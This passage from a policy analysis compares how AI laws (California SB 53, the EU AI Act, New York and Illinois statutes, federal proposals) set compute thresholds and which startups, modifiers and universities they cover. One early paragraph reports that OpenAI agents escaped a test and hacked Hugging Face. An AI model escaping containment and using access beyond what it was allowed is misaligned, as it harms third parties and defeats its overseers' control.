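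But the announcement may be broader than the plan. It also describes the testing as oversight of "powerful AI models," and several of the recommendations in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) apply to developers of large systems. For example, they would have to show they could shut down a model in an emergency. Incident reports would be due in 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state would license the auditors. None of the recommendations in either account changes the 10^26 figure.

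The report would, however, change the revenue test. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, agrees with the report that large spending on AI research should make a company a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, also welcomes the report's plan to fix the scope of existing state laws.

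A spending test could move an independent startup that has trained a model above 10^26 operations but earns little from SB 53's basic duties to the full set, including the fines. This would close a gap, since investors can give a laboratory billions of dollars before it sells anything. The effect on ordinary startups would depend on the spending threshold lawmakers chose. If they kept the rest of the definition, the test would reach only companies that had trained a model above 10^26 operations.

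A law can miss an event for reasons other than its compute threshold, as the incident behind much of this debate shows. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. The July 2025 draft also included a loss of control that damaged someone's "rights in money or property," and any unauthorized access to a model's parameters, whether or not anyone was hurt. SB 1047 went further and counted autonomous behavior that no user had requested, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A broader definition would require OpenAI to report more incidents without bringing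 any startups under the law.

The November report does not appear to be the annual review that SB 53 requires. The governor's office presents it as the result of his executive order, while SB 53 assigns the review to the Department of Technology. That department is part of the Government Operations Agency, so its review may well draw on the same work.

In either case, the recommendations have no legal force yet. An executive order can tell state agencies what to study and how quickly to carry out existing laws, but it can't rewrite the definitions in SB 53. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, 2026, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with them after he takes office in January. If they extend the law to more companies, that won't be scope creep, because the legislature will have decided it openly.

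However, the new law could make it easier to expand companies' duties later. If the legislature lets an agency write the baseline standards, the agency could add duties every year without further legislative approval. If the standards apply to every AI company, no threshold will protect small ones, and their duties will depend on what the agency writes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who praised the report, noted that it leaves the legislature to decide some important questions about the independent auditors, including who selects and pays them. For a startup, the cost of a required test may matter more than where the law sets its compute threshold.

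### Comparing the powers

| Power | Who decides | Can they lower the line? | Main limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, threshold of 10^25 | Commission | Yes | Must reflect the state of the art, veto by Parliament or Council, courts | 10^25 unchanged |
| EU, single model | Commission | Yes, for that model | Annex XIII criteria, courts | In force |
| EU, indicative 10^23 | Commission | Yes | Guidelines can't override the Act | Raised from 10^22 in the draft |
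| Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | Yes | Consultation with other departments | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency | Yes, but the cost floors stay | Approval by a state board, courts | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney general | Yes, for well-resourced frontier developers | Listed factors, new law needed to add smaller developers, courts | Removed in September 2025 |
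| SB 53 as enacted | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Only by passing a law | Ordinary legislative process | First review due January 1, 2027 |

In California, an agency that changes a regulation normally has to give the public at least 45 days to comment. A separate state office then checks that the agency had the authority to make the change and has shown why it is needed, and anyone affected can ask a court to strike it down. The attorney general's regulations would presumably have gone through the same steps. The California legislature could have overruled a regulation by passing a law, but it would not have had a veto like the one Parliament and the Council hold.

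### Speed, expertise and control

Supporters of delegation argue that a number in a statute goes out of date too quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any compute threshold come with a way to update it. The article also notes that new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, which makes it hard to choose a lasting number in advance.

Legislatures are slower than agencies, but a determined legislature might take only a few months longer. If California's Department of Technology recommends a new threshold on January 1, 2027, lawmakers could pass a bill by September, and it would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of six in that time. An EU delegated act could take effect three to six months after the Commission adopted it, and the compute needed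 would fall by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 over those months. The Commission would also need months to prepare the act. Delegation saves the most time when a legislature is divided or busy with other matters, because passing a bill can then take years.

Officials may also know more than lawmakers. Providers have to notify the Commission when they cross 10^25 operations, so it can see how many companies have done so and how large their models have become. Legislators mostly rely on outside estimates, which can be far off. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. But it doesn't require developers to publish their compute totals, the information most needed to review the threshold.

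Opponents of delegation worry that an agency will gradually extend its own reach. The Commission sets the threshold, supervises the companies above it and can fine them, so lowering it would give the Commission more companies to supervise. Elected representatives might never have to vote on the change, since a delegated act takes effect if Parliament and the Council do nothing. A startup that plans its training runs a year or two ahead would also find it harder to know which rules will apply.

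The short record so far gives these critics little support. The Commission raised its indicative figure tenfold, and the Commerce Department kept the threshold for models while slightly narrowing the one for clusters. Agencies also have a reason to keep thresholds high, because a small staff can't examine a hundred safety plans as carefully as ten. But officials made both choices before Anthropic disclosed that frontier models could stay below 10^26, so later officials may decide differently.

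How quickly a threshold needs updating also depends on what the law requires of the companies it covers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A badly placed threshold does limited harm if companies that cross it only have to publish a report, so the legislature can take its time to correct it. Setting the threshold too high or too low is more serious when crossing it can lead to an outside audit or a shutdown order, as under California's new proposals. That strengthens the case for fast correction, but also the case for having elected representatives decide.

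The July 2025 draft of SB 53 offered a reasonable compromise. It let the attorney general keep up with the richest developers but required a legislative vote before the law could extend to anyone else. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous abilities may soon reach developers that are neither rich nor at the frontier. The attorney general would then have had to wait for the legislature, just as the Department of Technology must now. Article 51(3) has no such limit, so if the Commission lowers the European threshold, the new number will apply to companies of every size.

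## Can the duties reach people who adapt, study or use a model?

A company that has never trained a large model may still come under these laws if it modifies one. When a business fine-tunes someone else's model on its own data, as many do, regulators have to decide whether the result is a new model and whether the original developer's compute counts toward the business's total. The European Commission has answered these questions in a way that keeps almost every small company out of scope. The American state laws leave them open.

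### The European one-third test

The AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider" but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes one. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats modifiers as providers only if their changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

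Suppose a developer trained the original model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The bar for a modifier is then:

3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

A startup that fine-tunes this model with 10^22 operations uses a thousandth of the compute that would make it a provider. At Grok 4's cost per operation, its run would cost about $10,000, and reaching the provider threshold would cost about $10 million.

The threshold is relative because training a large model on the same new data takes more compute than training a small one. A modifier crosses it by training the whole model on about a third as much text as the original developer used, which would be about 5.2 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B.

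The draft guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a law firm's summary, puts it at around 3 × 10^21 operations. The startup's $10,000 run would have been about three times that threshold.

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so the guidelines include a substitute for modifiers who don't know the figure and can't estimate it:

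| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| Compute known, or possible to estimate | One third of that compute |
| Compute unknown, model poses systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 (a third of 10^25) |
| Compute unknown, any other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) |

The substitute can be much stricter than the main test. If a developer used 6 × 10^24 operations but kept the figure secret, the main test's threshold would be 2 × 10^24. A modifier who couldn't estimate the developer's total would instead face a threshold 60 times lower, and could become a provider by spending about $33,000 on computing.

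A new provider's duties depend on whether the original model poses systemic risk. If it doesn't, the modifier documents only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. If it does, the law presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier, whatever its size, must then notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

A startup is much more likely to trigger the lighter duties than the heavier ones. A third of the compute used to train the small Qwen3-8B is about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which costs roughly $600,000 today and might cost $120,000 in 2030. A third of the compute for a model trained with at least 10^25 operations costs more than $3 million today. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to a model's training compute, far below the one-third threshold for either set of duties.

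The test also leaves a gap in who is responsible when a modification takes a model over the systemic-risk threshold. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the company added less than a third of the original compute, so it apparently doesn't become a provider, and the original developer didn't make the new version.

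Companies that fine-tune a closed model through its developer's online service can also argue that the developer made the modification. The guidelines treat control over the model's parameters as an important factor in deciding who made it, and the developer usually keeps that control in this arrangement.

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only "in exceptional circumstances." But in the guidelines, it predicts that more of them will cross the threshold as they use more compute, and warns that its approach may change. Like the 10^23 figure, the one-third figure appears only in the guidelines, so the Commission could lower it without Parliament or the Council being able to veto the change, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it.

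### Whose compute counts in California?

Under SB 53, a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model," according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53 has neither a one-third test nor a separate threshold for fine-tuning like the one in SB 1047.

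A startup could download an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^22. If the original run counts, the startup's version has a total of just over 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. The startup also trained that version, so it looks like a frontier developer.

But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The startup itself used a ten-thousandth of that amount. On this narrower reading, the startup isn't responsible for computing that another company paid for. The cumulative count instead stops a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting its own training into stages, for example 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training followed by 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning.

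The narrow reading fits the developer definition better, because the definition depends on how much computing "the person" used. It also fits the legislature's findings, which include the aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. However, a court could reasonably adopt the broad reading. Its supporters could argue that the definition refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and that those include the original run. The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

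Lawyers haven't settled whether a company that fine-tunes an open model must count the compute used to train the original model, either. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, writes that the statute "seems to say yes." His example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned one for customer service.

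Other legal guides are less direct. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and JD Supra's *California SB 53* both describe the compute count as covering the original training run and later changes, which doesn't settle whether one company's compute counts toward another's total. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies in New York, where the wording is the same, to check whether their own training exceeds the threshold, which is closer to the narrow reading. No court or state official is known to have ruled on this.

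Airbnb's case is hypothetical for now, because the public estimates for Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Moonshot models are all below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Once a developer releases the weights of a model above that threshold, the broad reading could make thousands of companies frontier developers without any change to the law.

The broad reading would most burden big companies outside the AI industry. A small startup would have only the basic duties, while Airbnb's revenue would subject it to the full set of duties and to fines. Airbnb might also struggle to describe the risks of a model whose original training it knew little about.

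Curl sees a problem with the narrow reading too. Companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, could build near-frontier products on open models with little oversight. He would count all the compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb but might include a startup whose only product is a fine-tuned model. He suggests that California's Department of Technology could make the change, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend it to the legislature.

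### New York and Illinois could reach different answers

New York copied California's definitions but gave its regulator more power. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed," according to the amended text from the New York State Senate. It could probably use this power to decide whether someone who modifies a model must count the original developer's compute. California gave no agency a comparable power, so the attorney general's enforcement decisions and the courts are more likely to settle the question there.

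On May 19, 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed two sentences on modified models. Under the first, the original developer would not have been responsible for a version made by an unaffiliated person. Under the second, that person would have been a frontier developer if they met the definition's requirements "with respect to that modified or derivative version." Two days later, another General Assembly amendment deleted both sentences.

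The deletion doesn't show which reading lawmakers preferred. Even the proposed sentences didn't settle whether a modifier would meet the requirements by adding a little training to a model already above the threshold. The final Illinois law lacks California's phrase about the computing a person "has used." It covers someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications." A modifier can still argue that its own training used far too little computing power, but the Illinois wording supports that argument less than California's does.

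The original developer also lost some certainty about what it must report. All three laws require it to report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models." If someone else downloads a model, removes its safeguards and causes a disaster, the developer might have to report the incident, or it might argue that the altered model is no longer its own.

### New York's distillation clause

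A company can also distill a large model into a new, smaller one instead of modifying it. The New York State Senate's original bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing to train the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

At Grok 4's cost per operation, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, so the clause covered models trained with far less compute than the general threshold of 10^26 operations. But it would have affected few startups, because the bill's duties applied only to a "large developer," meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A startup that spent $6 million on one distilled model would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the bill. It would have had to train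 about 17 such models to pass $100 million.

The clause mainly covered the smaller models that large laboratories distilled from their own, so OpenAI or Google could not have escaped the law by selling a cheap distilled model instead of the large model it came from. A fixed floor of $5 million would have exempted more distilled models each year as computing got cheaper.

New York's RAISE Act no longer covers a model just because it was distilled, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Since the March 2026 amendments, a distilled model must itself exceed 10^26 operations to be covered. The change therefore freed large developers from duties on many of their smaller models but made little difference to startups.

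Curl suggests that regulators may need to add the larger model's compute to the distilled model's total. The current definitions make that difficult because they count changes to "a preceding foundation model," and a distilled model is normally a separate model. It would be especially difficult for New York's regulator, which would be restoring by rule what the legislature had just removed.

Other ways of making a model smaller are harder to classify. The Center for Data Innovation lists quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision, and pruning, which removes some of them. Both change an existing model with little or no new training. If a state adopted the broad reading and considered the change "material," a company that quantized or pruned a model trained with more than 10^26 operations might have to count the operations from the original training run, although a company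 that distilled the same model would not.

Under the original bill, a company could also become a large developer by buying all the intellectual property rights to a frontier model, even if it had never trained anything. The amended definition depends on training, so buying a model is no longer enough.

### Universities and researchers

Studying a model without training it creates no duties under any of these laws. The state laws also make it easier for developers to give researchers access. In California and New York, sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as "deploying" it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report first. The Illinois General Assembly added research to the exempt purposes.

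Academics who modify models have less protection. Suppose that, to study safeguards, a private university in California fine-tunes an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, then posts the new version online. On the broad reading, the university would be a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report. If its annual revenue exceeded $500 million, it would also have to publish a safety framework, even if the experiment cost only a few thousand dollars.

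New York's academic exemption would prevent this result for only some universities. The original bill exempted research at any accredited college or university. The amended law exempts only those "in New York State," so a university elsewhere would not be exempt if its model operated in New York.

Public universities have a separate argument for being exempt in New York and Illinois. Both laws apply to a "person," which they define by listing businesses and other groups. The list ends with "any other nongovernmental organization," which suggests that state universities aren't covered, though neither statute mentions them. SB 53 doesn't define "person."

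In Europe, the exclusion for models built only for research protects most academic work. A university that releases a model more generally could also argue that it isn't supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity," as the Act's definition of the market requires. If several institutions build a model together and put it on the market, the guidelines usually treat the consortium's coordinator as the provider, so one university could be responsible for a model that many others helped to train.

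### Open-source developers

The three state laws treat open and closed models alike, so a developer that gives away a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has the same duties as a developer that sells access to one. SB 53 mentions the open-source community only as a group to consult in the annual review of its definitions.

The AI Act exempts providers of qualifying open models from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

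The conditions exclude many models that people loosely call open source. The license must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. A license does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very popular services to get further permission. A university that releases a model for "research use only" could therefore lose an exemption it would have kept by also allowing commercial use.

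A company can also lose the exemption because of how it makes money from a model. A startup can keep the exemption while selling optional support for a model that remains free. It loses the exemption if it charges businesses for a model that academics use for free, or if it offers the model only through its own website and shows advertisements there. Small open-source companies often change how they earn money, so they could lose the exemption without doing any new training.

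### Businesses that only use a model

A shop with an AI chatbot, or a software company that builds on Claude or GPT, is not a frontier developer under the state laws. Cheaper computing won't change that, because these companies don't train the model.

An aggressive regulator in New York or Illinois could try to use the loosely worded registration penalty, which applies to "any person," against a business customer. The customer would have a strong defense, because only large frontier developers have to file.

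In one situation, a business can become a model provider in the EU without training anything. Suppose an American developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, but a startup builds the model into an app and sells the app there anyway. Under the guidelines, the startup becomes the model's provider. If the model poses systemic risk, the startup would apparently have to meet the full set of duties, including tests it might be unable to run without the developer's help. It can avoid this by checking the license before entering the EU market.

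Otherwise, the original developer remains the model's provider. A business that builds the model into its own product may have duties under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems, which don't depend on training compute.

The more common burden is likely to come through contracts. In its client advice, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the law firm Shumaker agrees that the Illinois law doesn't regulate ordinary business users, but expects the law to change vendor contracts, the checks companies make before buying AI, and their plans for handling incidents.

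For example, the first evidence of a critical safety incident may be in a customer's records, so a developer with a 72-hour reporting deadline has a reason to require customers to report problems quickly, keep logs and cooperate with investigations. It may also want to restrict how customers modify the model. A customer that broke these terms wouldn't owe the state a fine under the act, but the developer could cut off its access to the model or sue.

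A developer can put the same terms in every contract. A business with five employees may have to accept them, because the revenue floor doesn't apply to private agreements and a small customer has little power to negotiate. Customers in Europe also benefit, because providers must tell businesses that build on their models about the models' intended tasks, technical requirements and acceptable uses, although qualifying open-source providers are exempt. There is little evidence yet of how much these contracts cost small businesses, and Shumaker's account is a forecast.

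### Who is exposed, group by group

| Group | Exposed now | Exposed if officials or courts read the law broadly | Out of reach without new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that fine-tune a model | EU, above one third of the original compute | States, if the original developer's compute counts. EU, if the Commission lowers the one-third figure | Companies whose models stay below 10^26 in total, in the states |
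| Companies that distill a model | Only if the new model's own training crosses a threshold | California and Illinois, if the larger model's compute counts, which is unlikely | Distilled models below 10^26 in New York, almost certainly |
| Universities | California and Illinois, if a private university trains above 10^26. EU, for commercial releases | Those that fine-tune a model already above 10^26 | Academic research at New York colleges. Researchers who only study a model |
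| Open-source developers | The same thresholds as others, with fewer EU duties below systemic risk | EU, if the Commission reads the license or payment conditions more strictly | Developers below 10^26, in the states |
| Ordinary deployers | EU, if the developer has barred European use. Elsewhere, mainly through contracts | New York and Illinois, under the "any person" penalty clause, though the argument is weak | Almost all other deployers, as far as the frontier-model duties go |

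## Would a lower line fall on startups?

The American laws cover few startups, mainly because training a model with more than 10^26 operations is so expensive. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 operations, and David Sacks objected that it would burden startups. Whether it would depends partly on the compute threshold but more on the law's condition for company size, which each of that year's federal proposals handles differently.

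### Four federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on June 4, 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on LessWrong, the draft covered developers that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. A follow-up post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that a company with rich investors and no sales could train frontier models without being covered.

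In July the two representatives introduced one part of that draft as a separate bill (H.R. 9925). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations and divides developers into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. It must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
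- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must add a safety framework, a yearly outside audit and registration.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed organization to assess its safety measures continuously.

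All these amounts include affiliates, and a developer recalculates them every month. Because they are three-year totals, the $50 million revenue test averages less than $17 million a year, which many startups could meet. The spending test excludes far more companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise any of these thresholds by regulation. The official would have to review them at least every two years, taking into account inflation, training costs and efficiency gains. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, notes that the official could not lower the thresholds. If better training methods produced dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to them.

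Anthropic first set out its proposal in a policy paper, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The company recommended covering developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It also recommended adjusting the revenue figure for inflation and having an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

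The company then turned these ideas into a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The 37-page draft, last edited on September 29, is unfinished. Its findings section is empty, and some penalties are blank or in brackets (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

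The policy paper would not cover small developers at all, but the draft bill defines anyone who trains a model above 10^25 operations as a "frontier developer" and applies the $500 million revenue test separately.

| Proposal | Compute threshold | Size test | Smaller developers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | No duties |
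| Anthropic's policy paper, June 2026 | 10^25 | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue and spending over 36 months | Transparency and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill, September 2026 | 10^25 | $500 million in revenue | Count as "frontier developers" |

None of these is law. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027. Semafor reported that Republican Senator Ted Cruz was then working on a separate bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, but they had not released the text.

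*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite its draft's section on preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules on the same subjects. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider how serious a threatened harm must be before a court can block a model. Neither change would affect the compute threshold.

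### Sacks's case against 10^25

Sacks wrote on October 17 that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies," but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He criticized it again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for leading models. He also argued that the rules would give rich laboratories an advantage because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

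Falling prices support his prediction. A training run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $10 million today, may cost less than $1 million by 2035. Many venture-backed companies could then afford it, while the largest developers would be training far bigger models. All of them would count as frontier developers under a fixed threshold.

The draft's definition of a frontier model could cover startups much sooner. Like California's, it counts compute from the original training run as well as from "any subsequent fine-tuning." If a court adopted the broad reading, any startup that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would have a frontier model. That reading makes little difference at 10^26, but at 10^25 it could affect many companies as soon as the law took effect.

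Sacks's comparison with the frontier is weaker. The proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run, although some laboratories may have used more without disclosing it. But some of Anthropic's frontier models took less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the threshold. A company training at the threshold may be much closer to the frontier in capability than Sacks's ratio suggests.

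### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic says its proposal is aimed at large developers. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic praised the law for sparing startups and smaller companies, which it thought less likely to build powerful models. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED was less sure, noting that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital and that a handful of promising startups could arguably reach that size.

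The company also argues that a lower threshold would newly cover more of its own models than its rivals'. Public estimates are consistent with this. Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 are already above 10^26, so a lower threshold wouldn't affect them, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it. However, OpenAI and Google haven't published compute totals for most of their recent models, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

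Covering more of its own models would also mean relatively little extra work for Anthropic. The company already publishes system cards and a safety framework, and it said that SB 53 would formalize practices it already followed. A new competitor would have to build the same procedures from scratch once it passed the revenue test. A single federal law would also spare Anthropic from following different rules in each state.

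Sacks invests in technology companies, which generally gain from lighter regulation, and he has advised President Trump on AI. In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic." Someone who doubts the danger has little reason to accept even a small burden on startups. But whatever the two men's motives, their predictions about startups can be tested against the wording of the proposals.

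### What a small developer would owe

Anthropic's June paper would exempt a startup with $40 million in revenue and a modest research budget, whether the startup used 10^25 operations or 10^27. If Congress adopted the paper's proposal, Sacks's prediction would be wrong for as long as the size test stayed in the law.

His objection has more force against the draft bill. A startup above 10^25 operations would be a frontier developer, although the revenue test would presumably keep it out of the large-developer tier. The draft borrows much of its wording from SB 53, and if its lower tier works the same way, its regular duties would be light. The bill would then cover more companies but require little of most of them.

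A small developer might still face a court order. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to suspend a dangerous model for an initial 45 days. The court would first have to consider the harm to "the frontier developer" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). That term includes small developers, so the power apparently reaches them too. A startup with one product might not survive 45 days without it. But an order would require an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it would rarely threaten an ordinary business.

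In some respects the FRONTIER Act is harder on small developers than Anthropic's draft or the state laws, despite its higher threshold. Its lowest tier has no size condition and, unlike the lower tier in the state laws, carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. Obernolte, though, said the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

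The bill also defines incidents more broadly. A startup would have to report a theft of its model's parameters, or a loss of control over the model, even if nobody was hurt. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, could suspend a model without first going to court, and that violating the order could cost up to $10 million a day.

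A startup's exposure therefore depends on how large a model it trains. If it uses 3 × 10^25 operations, only Anthropic's draft covers it. If it uses 1.2 × 10^26, both bills do, but only the FRONTIER Act states a daily fine for small developers. At Grok 4's prices, the smaller training run would cost about $30 million and the larger about $120 million, so many more startups could afford the smaller one.

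### Which growing companies would pass the size test?

Startups are meant to grow, so a revenue test may exempt a company only for a few years. If its revenue starts at R million dollars and grows by a fraction g each year, the time it takes to reach $500 million is:

years = ln(500 ÷ R) ÷ ln(1 + g)

| Revenue now | Growing 50% a year | Doubling every year | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
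| $10 million | 9.6 years | 5.6 years | 3.6 years |
| $40 million | 6.2 years | 3.6 years | 2.3 years |
| $150 million | 3.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

Inflation matters much less. Anthropic's paper would raise the $500 million figure with inflation. If Congress left that adjustment out, inflation of 3 percent a year would reduce the figure's real value to about $372 million after ten years. A startup that doubles its revenue every year would grow from $372 million to $500 million in about five months. The FRONTIER Act has no automatic adjustment, but the Under Secretary could raise its amounts for inflation.

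Most of the developers already above 10^25 are large. Of the 12 that Epoch AI had counted by June 2025, probably only Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu had less than $500 million in revenue that year, including their affiliates' revenue. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, reported only about $43 million in revenue for 2024, the year it released two models that Epoch AI estimates are above 10^25. A company with similar revenue and models would have been a frontier developer under Anthropic's draft if it operated in the United States, but not a large frontier developer.

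Anysphere, the startup behind the coding tool Cursor, may already be large enough for the full set of duties. Founded in 2022, it announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. Its Composer 2 model, released in March 2026, started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. An employee said at the time that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from that original model and the rest from Anysphere's own training. With Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5, this gives:

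- Total: 4 × 5.8 × 10^24 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP
- Anysphere's own share: 3 × 5.8 × 10^24 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Both figures are above 10^25, so Anysphere would apparently be covered even if it didn't have to count Moonshot's training. The figures are rough, and annualized revenue is a projection from recent months. Investors also valued the company at more than $29 billion in November 2025, so it is not a typical startup. Still, it is the sort of company Sacks has in mind, a young software business that most people would not call a frontier laboratory. The FRONTIER Act would not cover Composer 2, because its training compute is far below 10^26.

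The size test in the FRONTIER Act would take longer to meet. A startup that spent $10 million a month on AI development would never become a large frontier developer, because it would spend only $360 million in any 36 months. At $30 million a month it would reach the $1 billion threshold after about 33 months, but few startups can spend that much for that long. One that did would then have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, or until a year after the law's enactment, whichever was later.

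Whether the rules cover an established company outside the AI industry, such as Airbnb, can depend on which revenue counts. The state laws count all revenue, while Anthropic's June paper counts only revenue from AI. Airbnb earns little directly from selling AI, so the paper's proposal would cover it only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

### What compliance would cost

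Most of these laws are new, so there is little direct evidence of what they cost. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several language models, rather than companies, to estimate the work needed to comply with the version of New York's RAISE Act at the time. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly one full-time employee, and were lower for later years. That version put duties only on large developers, so a startup in a lower tier would need less time.

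At $150 an hour, the range comes to about $160,000 to $420,000. The burden looks very different depending on the size of the company:

| Compared with | First-year cost as a share |
|---|---|
| A $10 million training run (10^25 operations in 2026) | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| A $2 million training run (10^25 operations in 2030, if prices fall quickly) | 8% to 21% |
| $500 million in annual revenue | 0.03% to 0.08% |

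Sacks is right that a fixed cost is harder on small companies, and it could grow relative to their training budgets as computing gets cheaper. But this counts against the size test only if the full duties apply to small companies. For a startup that has just passed $500 million in revenue, even ten times Rinehart's upper cost estimate would be less than 1 percent of revenue.

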